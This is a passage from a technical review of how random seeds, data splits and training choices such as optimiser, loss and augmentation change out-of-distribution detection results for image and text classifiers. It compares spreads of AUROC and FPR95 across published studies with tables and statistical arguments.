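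The two kinds of detector differed less in stability on the MobileNets, whose accuracy was 74.75% with a standard deviation of 0.31 points. On SVHN, the logit-based detectors also varied widely, with ranges of 15 to 18 points, compared with 20 to 23 for nearest neighbour and Mahalanobis. On CIFAR-10, the near-OOD set for these networks, no detector had a standard deviation above 2.25 points.

Ten runs are enough to establish differences this large, but not to measure them precisely. If results are roughly Gaussian, a standard deviation estimated from n runs has a relative error of about

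1 / √(2(n − 1))

This is 24% for ten runs, 35% for five and 50% for three. With ten other seeds, the nearest-neighbour figure of 14.89 could easily have been 11 or 19, but it was very unlikely to be 1.

### Different training images

Public benchmarks come with fixed training and test sets, but someone who collects their own data has to split it, usually at random. Szyc and colleagues imitated this by pooling the original training and test images and re-splitting them ten times in the same proportion. Accuracy again varied little. The ResNets averaged 94.41%, with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, and the MobileNets averaged 74.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.50 points.

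For the MobileNets with SVHN, the AUROC of every detector varied by more than ten points. Four of the seven detectors ranked first on at least one split, and the Mahalanobis detector's rank ranged from first to last.

This time the logit-based detectors were often the less stable ones. With CIFAR-10 as OOD data, MSP had a standard deviation of 7.79 points and energy 6.77, compared with 1.52 for nearest neighbour. The FPR95 of the maximum logit had a standard deviation of 23.1 points and a range of 53.7. A standard deviation can't be larger than half the range, here 26.9, and comes this close only if most results lie near one end or the other. The ten networks therefore probably fell into two groups, one much better at detection than the other, and the average of 65.7% may not be close to the result of any of them.

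The ResNet results can't show whether the split or the seed matters more, because the two sets of networks probably differed in something besides chance. If even a one-bit change causes the full variation between runs, then new training images should cause at least as much variation as a new seed. Yet the nearest-neighbour detector's standard deviation on SVHN was 3.13 points across splits and 14.89 across seeds. Average accuracy also differed by 1.7 points between the two experiments, about six times its standard deviation within either one.

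### Text classifiers

Developers usually build a text classifier by adding an output layer to a pretrained language model such as BERT and fine-tuning the whole network on labelled examples. Every run starts from the same pretrained weights, so the seed affects only the new layer's initial weights and the random choices made during fine-tuning. This might make out-of-distribution detection more consistent across seeds.

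Szyc and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with eight seeds to sort news articles into world news, sport and business, and used science and technology articles as OOD data. Accuracy averaged 97.49%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. But the AUROC of MSP, the steadiest detector on the ResNets, averaged 71.06%, with a standard deviation of 11.79 points and a range of 35.68 points. The standard deviation of AUROC was 7.54 points for energy, 5.21 for nearest neighbour and 2.57 for Mahalanobis. Four of the seven detectors ranked first or second with one seed and last with another.

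Measured by FPR95 alone, MSP would have looked poor but stable. Szyc and colleagues found that it wrongly accepted 83.2% of the science articles on average, with a range of only 5.3 points across the eight seeds. The large differences in AUROC come from how the accepted articles scored compared with most of the familiar ones.

The BERT result fits what Kwok and colleagues found about pretrained networks. These networks were orders of magnitude more stable under small disturbances than randomly initialised ones, but their stability varied greatly between tasks, and in some cases more pretraining made a language model less stable. Kwok and colleagues did not measure OOD detection, so their findings only make the BERT result less surprising.

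Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) varied the seed and the checkpoint together in a much larger text study, *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*. They fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on four datasets with three seeds each, saved checkpoints between 1,000 and 20,000 training steps, and tested them on eight OOD datasets. The classifiers had converged after about 3,000 steps, and their validation loss did not rise later. But detection got worse with longer training in nearly every case, and the false positive rate worsened more than AUROC. The exception was the Mahalanobis detector on RoBERTa. The decline that Cheng and colleagues saw in image classifiers therefore also occurs in fine-tuned text classifiers.

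The same study is less informative about seeds because its standard deviations pool seeds with checkpoints, datasets and language models. Averaged over all of these, MSP had an AUROC of 89.7% with a standard deviation of 9.1 points, and Mahalanobis had 93.8% with 9.8 points. A detector that did well on film reviews and badly on newsgroup posts would have a large deviation even if every seed gave identical results. The eight BERT runs are better evidence for the effect of the seed alone on text.

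### ImageNet classifiers

A classifier trained on larger images than CIFAR's, with a thousand classes and over a million photographs, might be more consistent across seeds. To find out, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet with five different seeds. All five networks had an accuracy between 74.25% and 74.46%. Their OOD data were iNaturalist (photographs of plants), two collections of scenes, and textures.

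How much the results varied between networks depended heavily on the detector. RankFeat removes the strongest component of a network's features before it computes a score. On iNaturalist, its FPR95 was 66.01%, 58.49%, 59.53%, 84.70% and 46.58% for the five networks, while MSP's stayed between 55.68% and 60.97%. RankFeat's FPR95 also varied widely on SUN, one of the scene collections, from 34.70% to 75.53%.

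The better detector on iNaturalist differs between the fourth and fifth networks. On the fourth, the energy score did better, with an FPR95 of 53.31% compared with 84.70% for RankFeat. On the fifth, RankFeat did better, with 46.58% compared with 60.92% for energy. A researcher with only one of these networks would have had no sign that the ranking could reverse.

On iNaturalist, the fifth network had the best RankFeat result of the five but the worst MSP result. On textures, it had the best MSP result. So whether a seed is good depends on the detector and the OOD dataset, and testing one detector on one dataset can't identify a generally good seed.

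Fang and colleagues also trained three vision transformers (T2T-ViT-14), which process an image as a sequence of patches. They conclude that detection varies less between these networks, especially for logit-based detectors. For MSP, this is true on three of the four OOD datasets, but on iNaturalist the standard deviation of FPR95 was 1.95 points, compared with 1.87 for the DenseNets. Feature-based detectors still varied a lot. For example, RankFeat's FPR95 on textures was 52.41% for one transformer and about 68% for the other two. With only three runs, any of these standard deviations could be off by half, so the evidence that detection varies less between transformers is weak.

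On CIFAR-10, the results for ten WideResNet-28-10 networks are hard to reconcile with those for the ResNets. With SVHN as OOD data, nearest neighbour varied least across the networks, with an AUROC of 96.46% and a standard deviation of 0.63 points. Its FPR95 had a standard deviation of 4.76 points, compared with 11.32 for energy and 18.53 for Mahalanobis. The average FPR95 for Mahalanobis was only 12.07%, and since a rate can't be negative, such a large standard deviation means that most of the networks did very well and one or two did badly.

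The table shows the standard deviation of AUROC, in percentage points, for the main experiments.

| Study | Classifier | Training and OOD data | Runs | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szyc and colleagues | ResNet | CIFAR-10, SVHN | 10 seeds | 1.09 | 1.52 | 6.29 | 14.89 |
| Szyc and colleagues | MobileNet-v2 | CIFAR-100, SVHN | 10 seeds | 4.21 | 4.75 | 7.08 | 7.63 |
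| Szyc and colleagues | MobileNet-v2 | CIFAR-100, SVHN | 10 splits | 7.78 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 4.27 |
| Szyc and colleagues | BERT | News subjects | 8 seeds | 11.79 | 7.54 | 2.57 | 5.21 |
| Fang and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, SVHN | 10 seeds | 1.37 | 1.80 | 3.94 | 0.63 |
| Fang and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | ImageNet, iNaturalist | 5 seeds | 0.45 | 0.95 | 4.22 | – |
| Fang and colleagues | T2T-ViT-14 | ImageNet, iNaturalist | 3 seeds | 0.40 | 1.43 | 9.20 | – |

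MSP is the steadiest detector in four rows of the table, nearest neighbour in two and Mahalanobis in one. The table therefore doesn't support, as a general rule, the conclusion Szyc and colleagues draw from their ResNets that feature-based detectors are more sensitive. The size of the effect also varies widely. On the same pair of datasets, the nearest-neighbour detector has a standard deviation of 14.89 points in one study and 0.63 in another. Benchmark tables such as the one in *RankOOD* (2025) often list spreads of a few tenths of a point.

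### When chance picks the winner

Researchers often average each detector's results over five runs and judge the detector with the best average to be the best. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, examined how often repeating such a comparison would lead to the same choice. They used a common test in which some classes of a dataset serve as ID data and the rest as OOD data.

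The first experiment used five fixed ways of dividing the ten MNIST digits into known and unknown classes. For each division, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 with 100 seeds and measured the AUROC of maximum softmax probability (MSP). The AUROC varied considerably between seeds within each division, as well as between divisions. Each seed also changed which images went into the training set, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the data split from the seed's other effects on training.

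To compare detection methods, they ran five of them 1,000 times each on larger datasets, including SVHN and CIFAR-10. They then drew five results per method at random, recorded which method had the best average, and repeated this 10,000 times. ODIN usually won most often, but two other methods also had a substantial chance of coming first: temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, and OpenMax, which adds an "other" class to the network's output.

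A statistical test gave similar results. Five or fewer runs were enough to establish a difference at the 5% significance level for only six of the pairs of methods compared. For several pairs, even 1,000 runs were not enough, but the methods in those pairs may be equally good, in which case no number of runs would separate them.

The contest also overstates the role of chance when the classes are already fixed, because each run split the classes into known and unknown differently. The ResNet results of Szyc and colleagues allow a rough estimate for fixed classes. On SVHN, MSP led nearest neighbour by 8.9 points on average, with standard deviations of 1.09 and 14.89 respectively. If both results were Gaussian and independent, nearest neighbour would still score higher in about 27% of comparisons between single runs and 9% of comparisons between five-run averages. Neither assumption is quite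 right, and independence is doubtful because the two detectors would normally share a network, but the estimate shows how a detector that leads by almost nine points on average can still lose a single comparison.

### Reseeding the detector or the network

Some detectors have random parts of their own, so a reported spread may reflect the detector's seed, the classifier's seed, or both. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) trains a small extra network on top of the classifier and uses it as the detector. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, average AUROC ranged from 94.02% to 94.17% across five detector seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 points. Across differently seeded classifiers, the standard deviation was between 0.39 and 0.59 points, roughly 6 to 10 times as large. Reseeding only the detector would therefore have missed most of the variation.

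The mistake is easy to make with large language models, where retraining the detector takes far less compute than retraining the model. *TRACE* (2026) detects harmful text from language models. Across three detector seeds on Qwen3-8B, its AUROC had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. All three runs used the same learned representation of the text, and *TRACE* notes that the result doesn't cover variation between independently trained representations. Even with a shared representation, the false positive rate at a fixed threshold had standard deviations of 1.0 to 2.8 points. This is only a parallel case, because harmful text is not the same as OOD text.

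*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studied probes, small models that read a language model's internal activations and predict whether its answer is correct. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, it found that design choices with little effect on familiar data, such as how the probe combines information from the words of an answer, can have a large effect on unfamiliar data. The same could be true of seeds, in which case the spread between seeds on familiar data would understate the spread on unfamiliar data. However, the probes detect wrong answers rather than OOD inputs, and here too only the probe changed, not the language model's weights.

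*Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) retrained whole networks with three seeds. The networks simulate physical systems such as a bouncing ball, and the paper tested a score that flags their simulation errors. Across 54 test conditions, the median standard deviation of AUROC was at most 4 points. The largest was 6 points, in a far-OOD test of the bouncing ball. The paper's main conclusions held for every seed, but a rare bad run can easily fail to appear among only three.

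*DUO* (2026) detects OOD images with a diffusion model (a network that learns to generate images) instead of a classifier. Across five seeds, its AUROC averaged 99.96% with the face collection CelebA as ID data, with a standard deviation of 0.04 points, and 68.04% with CIFAR-100, with a standard deviation of 1.72 points. At least part of the difference in standard deviation is the ceiling effect from the Gaussian formula, since an average AUROC of 99.96% leaves almost no room to vary.

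The cost of retraining is the main obstacle to better measurements for large classifiers. Szyc and colleagues recommend several training runs and confidence intervals as standard practice, but concede that this can be impractical for large models.

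## Why studies disagree about the size of the seed effect

Benchmark tables based on several training runs usually show far smaller differences between seeds than the nearest-neighbour detector's 50-point range. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times. The same detector's AUROC averaged 90.64% on near-OOD data and 92.96% on far-OOD data, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.14 points. Cheng and colleagues trained five such networks and got an average AUROC of 94.39% over six OOD datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points.

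A study with more runs also found small differences. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, trained a ResNet-50 with nine seeds to recognise 100 dog breeds from ImageNet. They tested ten post-hoc detectors on 26 other breeds and on 20 classes that aren't dogs, then repeated the experiment with networks that learned all 100 breeds as a single class alongside 99 other classes. Across all tests, the standard deviation of AUROC ranged from 0.2 to 1.7 points, and from 0.3 to 0.9 for the nearest-neighbour detector.

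Some detectors vary widely even in the benchmark tables. Across the CIFAR-10 networks of Zhang and colleagues, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.30 points, while RankFeat's AUROC on far-OOD data had a standard deviation of 5.06 points. For Gram, which checks correlations between activations, the standard deviation of AUROC was 4.83 points on near-OOD data. For OpenGAN, it was 15.51 points on far-OOD data, but OpenGAN trains an extra network, so part of that variation may come from the detector's seed.

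The seed effect can also differ between two versions of the same detector. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* includes a test on hospital records in which the OOD data are ordinary records with one value multiplied by 10, 100 or 1,000. Across five seeds, the standard deviation for the plain Mahalanobis detector never exceeded 1.4 points. For relative Mahalanobis, which also takes into account the distance to the training data as a whole, it was 1.3, 7.4 and 13.0 points for the three factors.

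The choice of detector therefore explains part of the disagreement between studies, but not why the nearest-neighbour detector has a standard deviation of 14.89 points in one experiment and a fraction of a point in others.

### Ranges and standard deviations

Some of the contrast comes from comparing different quantities. A range grows with the number of runs, while a standard deviation does not grow systematically. For n independent results from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected range is

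E[range] = σ · ∫ [1 − Φ(x)ⁿ − (1 − Φ(x))ⁿ] dx

The integral is over all x. A point x lies inside the range unless all n results fall above it or all fall below it, and the two subtracted terms are the probabilities of these cases. The expected range is about 1.7σ for three runs, 2.3σ for five and 3.1σ for ten. A paper that reports the range of ten runs will therefore give a number about three times as large as a paper that reports the standard deviation of the same results.

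Szyc and colleagues found a standard deviation of 14.89 points for their nearest-neighbour detector, which implies an expected range of about 46 points, close to the 50 they observed. Reporting the range makes the effect look larger, but even the standard deviation is unusually large.

Standard deviations estimated from very few runs are imprecise, and they are more often too low than too high. With three Gaussian results, the chance that the estimate is below a fraction c of the true value is 1 − exp(−c²), so it is less than half the true value 22% of the time. For example, when Long and colleagues used MSP to detect unfamiliar breeds, the standard deviation was 0.2 points with three seeds and 0.5 with nine.

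Chance variation among three runs is still a poor explanation for the nearest-neighbour results. On SVHN alone, the detector's standard deviation across the three benchmark networks was 0.30 points. If the true standard deviation were 14.89 points, a set of three runs would give an estimate that low about once in 2,500 times.

This calculation assumes Gaussian results. If a network usually worked well but occasionally failed badly, three runs could easily miss the failures. But the false positive rates in the supplement by Szyc and colleagues don't fit a single failure among ten networks. Their standard deviation is 19.23 points and their range is 46.65 points. If nine networks had agreed and one had differed by the full range, the standard deviation would have been at most 14.8 points. Poor results must therefore have been fairly common in that experiment, so the three networks of Zhang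 and colleagues, the five of Cheng and colleagues and the ten WideResNets of Fang and colleagues should have included some too.

### Averages over several OOD datasets

Benchmark papers often average AUROC over several OOD datasets before computing the standard deviation. If AUROC varies on only one of four datasets, the average varies a quarter as much as AUROC on that dataset. If it varies equally and independently on all four, the average varies half as much as AUROC on each one. Averaging doesn't reduce the variation only when all four rise and fall together.

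Averaging over datasets can hide much of the seed effect. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* lists results for each dataset separately. For the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-100 networks, the standard deviation is 6.40 points on SVHN but below one point on MNIST, Textures and Places365. The far-OOD average over these four datasets has a standard deviation of 1.39 points. SVHN's variation alone would give 1.60 points, so the results on the other three datasets must have tended to move in the opposite direction. On CIFAR-10 networks, ASH, which sets many activations to zero before computing the logits, has a standard deviation of 6.41 points on SVHN and 2.58 on the far-OOD average.

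Papers also differ in how they compute the spread of an average, the number printed after the "±" sign. For Mahalanobis over all six CIFAR-100 test sets, the same table gives 2.66 points, which matches the root mean square of the six separate standard deviations. The standard deviation of the six-dataset average itself can't be more than about one point, because it is 0.09 for the near-OOD average and 1.39 for the far-OOD average.

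These detailed results come from the benchmark's three pretrained networks rather than new training runs, so the table's near-OOD and far-OOD averages for older detectors exactly match those of Zhang and colleagues. Papers that reuse these networks can add new detectors, but they add no independent evidence about how much training runs differ. If the three networks happened to be unusually alike, every such paper would report spreads that are too small.

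Averaging does not explain the nearest-neighbour results either, because their standard deviation of 0.30 points is for SVHN alone, the same OOD dataset on which Szyc and colleagues found 14.89 points.

### AUROC near its limit, and FPR95

The ceiling on AUROC explains only a little of the difference. The benchmark's nearest-neighbour detector averaged 92.67% on SVHN, and the one in the seed experiment averaged 76.84%. Under the Gaussian formula, the same small change in the gap between mean scores moves AUROC about 2.2 times as much at 76.84% as at 92.67%. The standard deviations, 0.30 in the benchmark and 14.89 in the seed experiment, differ by a factor of about 50, and the ceiling accounts for a factor of only about two. This approximation is rough for changes as large as those in the seed experiment.

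None of the explanations so far applies to the dog experiment. The nearest-neighbour detector's average AUROC for unfamiliar breeds was 75.2%, well below the ceiling, and the test used a single OOD dataset and nine seeds. Yet the standard deviation across seeds was only 0.7 points. The OOD images came from ImageNet, like the training images, so the result doesn't rule out larger differences on far-OOD data.

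The choice of metric matters as well. Suppose that ID and OOD scores have the same standard deviation and that only the gap between their means changes. Write d for the gap divided by that standard deviation. Differentiating the two Gaussian formulas gives

(change in FPR95) / (change in AUROC) ≈ −√2 · exp(1.645d − d²/4 − 1.353)

The minus sign means that FPR95 falls as AUROC rises. At an AUROC of 90%, FPR95 changes by about 3.2 points for each point of AUROC, and at 95% it changes by about 4.3 points. The two metrics are equally sensitive at an AUROC of roughly 69%, and below that FPR95 changes less than AUROC.

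Cheng and colleagues' results follow this pattern. On CIFAR-10, the energy score averaged 92.24% AUROC, with standard deviations of 1.02 points for AUROC and 3.43 for FPR95. For Mahalanobis, the standard deviations were 1.13 and 4.63. GradNorm, a gradient-based detector, performed no better than chance on the same networks, with standard deviations of 5.55 points for AUROC but only 2.53 for FPR95.

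In Szyc and colleagues' nearest-neighbour results on CIFAR-100 images, AUROC also varied more than FPR95, with a standard deviation of 7.68 points compared with 3.22. The average AUROC was 64.27%. A paper that reports only FPR95 will usually show a larger seed effect than one that reports only AUROC, but for a weak detector it can show a smaller one.

### Drawing different test images

Szyc and colleagues had far more OOD images than they needed, so they drew 10,000 at random for each test. To measure the effect of this choice, they kept the networks fixed and drew the images 100 times. AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.27 points, depending on the detector and datasets, and the largest range was 1.5 points. The supplement gives standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.47 points for FPR95. (The main paper and the supplement assign the AUROC figures to opposite networks. The supplement's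 version fits the seed experiment better.)

The random draw of OOD images can add only limited variation to any detector's AUROC. AUROC is the average, over the OOD images, of the share of ID images that score above each one. That share lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5. Averaging over 10,000 independently drawn images divides this by 100, so the draw gives AUROC a standard deviation of at most half a point. Even if every run had used new OOD images, the draw could not have produced a standard deviation of 14.89 points.

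The limit is higher for small test sets. It is about two points for the mislabelled ImageNet set, which has 655 images. But most benchmarks use the same test images for every run, so the choice of images doesn't add to the differences they report between seeds.

### The nearest-neighbour detector

These explanations are largely ruled out, so the networks themselves are the most likely source of the difference. The table compares nearest-neighbour results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The benchmark's results for individual OOD datasets come from *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*.

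| Networks | Runs | Accuracy | AUROC on SVHN | AUROC on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szyc and colleagues, different seeds | 10 | 92.73% | 76.84 ± 14.89 | 64.27 ± 7.68 |
| Szyc and colleagues, different data splits | 10 | 94.41% | 86.66 ± 3.13 | 82.05 ± 4.06 |
| Szyc and colleagues, first ResNet version | 1 | 94.50% | 92.54 | 86.37 |
| Szyc and colleagues, second ResNet version | 1 | 93.64% | 93.61 | 88.58 |
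| Szyc and colleagues, third ResNet version | 1 | 92.91% | 88.94 | 86.90 |
| Zhang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 3 | 95.06% | 92.67 ± 0.30 | 89.73 ± 0.14 |

Szyc and colleagues trained the three ResNet versions, all public implementations of ResNet-101 or ResNet-110, to find out whether small differences in architecture matter. Their nearest-neighbour results on these networks are fairly close to the benchmark's, so their detector is unlikely to contain an error that ruins every result.

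Low accuracy doesn't explain the poor results in the seed experiment either. The third version was only 0.18 points more accurate than the average network in that experiment, but its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was almost 23 points higher.

The difference between the seed and data-split experiments is also too large to be due to chance. On CIFAR-100, the nearest-neighbour averages differ by 17.8 points, more than six times the standard error of that difference. Mahalanobis differs by 19.0 points, from 63.94% to 82.97%, while the energy score rises by only 0.8 points and MSP by 2.1. Whatever changed affected the features much more than the logits. Szyc and colleagues say they changed only the factor under study, and they don't discuss the discrepancy.

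One possible cause is the length of the feature vectors, although scaling them to a common length would probably not have been enough to make distance-based detectors stable on the networks Szyc and colleagues tested. Sun and colleagues scale every vector to length one before measuring distances, but Szyc and colleagues don't say whether they did. Without scaling, a network that gives some inputs unusually long vectors could produce very different distances. However, Szyc and colleagues also tested a local outlier factor based on cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between vectors. On SVHN, its standard deviation across the ten seeds was still 6.30 points, close to the 7.03 of the Euclidean version.

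The number of features is another possible cause of the instability. Szyc and colleagues used mostly ResNet-152, whose last feature layer has about 2,000 features, compared with 512 in a ResNet-18. They suggest that 5,000 training images per class are too few to describe the data reliably in so many dimensions. But Long and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks also have 2,048 features and were trained on only about 1,300 images per breed. The nearest-neighbour detector was stable on them, so many features and few images aren't enough to cause the instability.

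The studies also ended training differently. Zhang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with a smoothly falling learning rate and used validation data to choose the checkpoint. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 epochs. Szyc and colleagues stopped each run according to its training loss, so a new seed could also change the length of training. Detection on SVHN fluctuated strongly between neighbouring epochs in their networks, so stopping at different epochs may have increased the differences between seeds. None of these studies tested this by training the same networks both for a fixed number of epochs and with a stopping rule based on training loss.

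Long and colleagues found a similarly unstable nearest-neighbour detector in another experiment, although they based their detectors on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark code. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise the style of an image, such as painting or photograph, and used quick line drawings as an unfamiliar style. Across three seeds, nearest neighbour had an average AUROC of 53.9% with a standard deviation of 18.9 points, so the best and worst runs were at least 32 points apart. On the same networks, MSP averaged 94.8% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. When they retrained on three different selections of object classes, nearest neighbour was again unstable, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points.

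Long and colleagues suggest that a network trained on styles may place some of the drawings among training images of a familiar style, so their nearest neighbours are deceptively close. This would explain a low AUROC, but it would explain the variation only if the drawings ended up near familiar images in some runs and far from them in others. Long and colleagues did not check this. With infographics as the unfamiliar style, the detector averaged 90.3% with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. The stability of the results can therefore depend heavily on the OOD dataset, even with the same detector, architecture and kind of training.

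### Typical spreads

The table below gives standard deviations of AUROC in percentage points. In all but the last two rows, the spread is at most about half a point for MSP and one point for energy and nearest neighbour, while Mahalanobis reaches 2.4 points. In the last two rows, the logit-based detectors vary much less than nearest neighbour. Where a row averages several OOD datasets, the spread on a single dataset can be several times larger.

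| Study | Training data and classifier | OOD data | Runs | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Near, average of 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 2.40 | 0.20 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Far, average of 4 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 1.36 | 0.14 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Far, average of 4 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 1.39 | 0.17 |
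| Zhang and colleagues | 200 ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 | Near, average of 2 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Cheng and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Average of 6 | 5 | 0.26 | 1.02 | 1.13 | 0.27 |
| Cheng and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Average of 6 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Cheng and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Average of 6 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
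| Long and colleagues | 100 dog breeds, ResNet-50 | 26 other breeds | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.7 |
| Long and colleagues | Five image styles, ResNet-50 | Quick line drawings | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 | – | 18.9 |
| Szyc and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 6.84 | 7.68 |

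## Changing the training recipe

A change to the training recipe may consistently improve or worsen out-of-distribution detection, whereas a new random seed affects it unpredictably. If recipes have consistent effects, engineers could learn which ones to avoid. To find out, researchers have to train several networks with each recipe, because even networks trained with the same recipe differ by chance.

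Let y be the AUROC of one detector on the network trained with recipe r and seed s:

y_rs = μ + τ_r + ε_rs

Here μ is the overall average, τ_r is the lasting effect of the recipe, and ε_rs is chance variation with standard deviation σ. With one network per recipe, we can measure only the sum τ_r + ε_rs. With n networks per recipe, chance still contributes a variance of σ²/n to each recipe's average. The averages would therefore differ a little even if all the recipes were equivalent, so we can establish a recipe effect only when they differ by more than chance would explain.

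### The optimiser

The optimiser is the rule that turns the gradient of the loss into a change in the weights. In *The Effect of Optimization Methods on the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Approaches*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and Salay (2020) trained a small network on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing. On each dataset, they used seven common optimisers, with five sets of initial weights for each.

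With digits as ID data and clothing as OOD data, the average FPR95 of MSP ranged from 7.2% for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to 11.4% for Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. But the five Adam networks alone ranged from 7.5% to 16.5%. If the seven optimisers were equivalent, the variation within each one suggests that their averages would have a variance of about 1.5. The actual variance was 1.8, so this test gives almost no evidence that the optimiser matters for MSP. For AUROC, the averages varied slightly less than expected by chance.

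Abdelzad and colleagues found a larger difference between optimisers with a Mahalanobis detector that they applied to the logits instead of the features. With clothing as ID data and random noise as OOD data, the detector performed much better than MSP on a network trained with SGD, but worse than MSP on one trained with Adamax, a variant of Adam. However, these results appear to come from one network per optimiser, so chance may explain the reversal.

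They also propose a robustness score, the standard deviation of a detection metric divided by its mean. They give less weight in both calculations to optimisers whose five runs disagree, which understates the risk for anyone using those optimisers. By this score, the two best optimisers for MSP were SGD and Nadam on MNIST but RMSprop and SGD on Fashion-MNIST, so the ranking changed even between two very similar experiments.

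### The loss

There is better evidence that the loss matters. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks with four losses, five times each, on three of the standard benchmark's training sets.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Prototype loss gives each class a point in feature space and converts distances from these points into probabilities. Average precision (AP) loss rewards the network for ranking images of a class above all other images. Triplet loss compares an image a with an image p of the same class and an image n of another class:

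L = max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + 1)

D is the squared distance between two images' features. The loss is zero when D(a, n) exceeds D(a, p) by at least 1.

| Training data | Loss | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 94.95% | 88.23 ± 0.42 | 90.98 ± 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Prototype | 95.06% | 87.87 ± 0.37 | 91.28 ± 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | AP | 94.93% | 88.80 ± 0.19 | 92.34 ± 0.53 |
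| CIFAR-10 | Triplet | 93.56% | 88.85 ± 0.20 | 92.25 ± 0.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.10% | 80.94 ± 0.24 | 80.46 ± 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | Prototype | 78.18% | 79.95 ± 0.33 | 79.85 ± 1.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | AP | 77.21% | 79.32 ± 0.27 | 77.68 ± 1.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | Triplet | 69.00% | 76.95 ± 0.27 | 80.50 ± 1.05 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Cross-entropy | 86.66% | 83.54 ± 0.19 | 91.16 ± 0.25 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Prototype | 86.07% | 80.78 ± 0.17 | 89.73 ± 0.23 |
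| 200 ImageNet classes | AP | 86.71% | 82.47 ± 0.20 | 90.54 ± 0.28 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Triplet | 68.12% | 74.44 ± 0.14 | 84.70 ± 0.23 |

Genç and colleagues acknowledge that most of these comparisons mix the effect of the loss with that of the detector. The score was the distance to the nearest training image for triplet loss, and MSP or entropy for the other losses. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes.

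Cross-entropy and AP are easier to compare, because both used entropy on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100 they also had the same learning rate, so the loss was the only deliberate difference. The networks were almost equally accurate, but cross-entropy led by 1.6 points of AUROC on near-OOD data and 2.8 points on far-OOD data. These gaps are about 10 and 4.5 times their standard errors, too large to be due to chance. On CIFAR-10 the order was reversed, and AP led by 1.4 points on far-OOD data, again more than four standard errors. So the loss had a repeatable effect on each dataset, but the direction depended on the dataset.

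### Network versions and augmentation

Szyc and colleagues found much larger differences, though apparently from a single run for each setting. They compared three public versions of ResNet that differ in architecture rather than training, but papers often call such versions simply "ResNet". With SVHN as OOD data, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 88.99% on the first version, 80.05% on the second and 70.13% on the third. Accuracy fell in the same order, but by only 1.6 points in total.

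The feature-based detectors changed less. Mahalanobis stayed between 89.69% and 91.29%, and nearest neighbour varied by less than five points. But the feature-based detectors varied most in the same researchers' seed experiment, so no detector type was steady under both kinds of change.

The maximum logit's 18.9-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Its score had a standard deviation of 1.51 points across ten seeds, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.1. For chance to explain the drop, the third version would have to be far more sensitive to the seed than the network in that experiment. Nobody knows which detail of the architecture is responsible, because public versions can differ in filter sizes, pooling and number of layers at the same time.

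Szyc and colleagues also trained networks with different augmentations. The table gives their ResNet results, with AUROC on SVHN except in the last column.

| Augmentation | Accuracy | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Energy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.64% | 79.25 | 80.14 | 80.10 | 74.15 | 78.88 | 81.10 |
| Colour changes | 87.98% | 83.93 | 84.07 | 83.98 | 75.89 | 88.23 | 84.48 |
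| Blanking out rectangles | 89.27% | 85.59 | 87.68 | 87.74 | 60.26 | 61.16 | 85.81 |
| MixUp | 89.41% | 88.62 | 51.27 | 29.08 | 89.25 | 84.39 | 70.73 |
| Cropping and padding | 94.01% | 90.98 | 93.32 | 93.45 | 88.39 | 91.52 | 88.81 |
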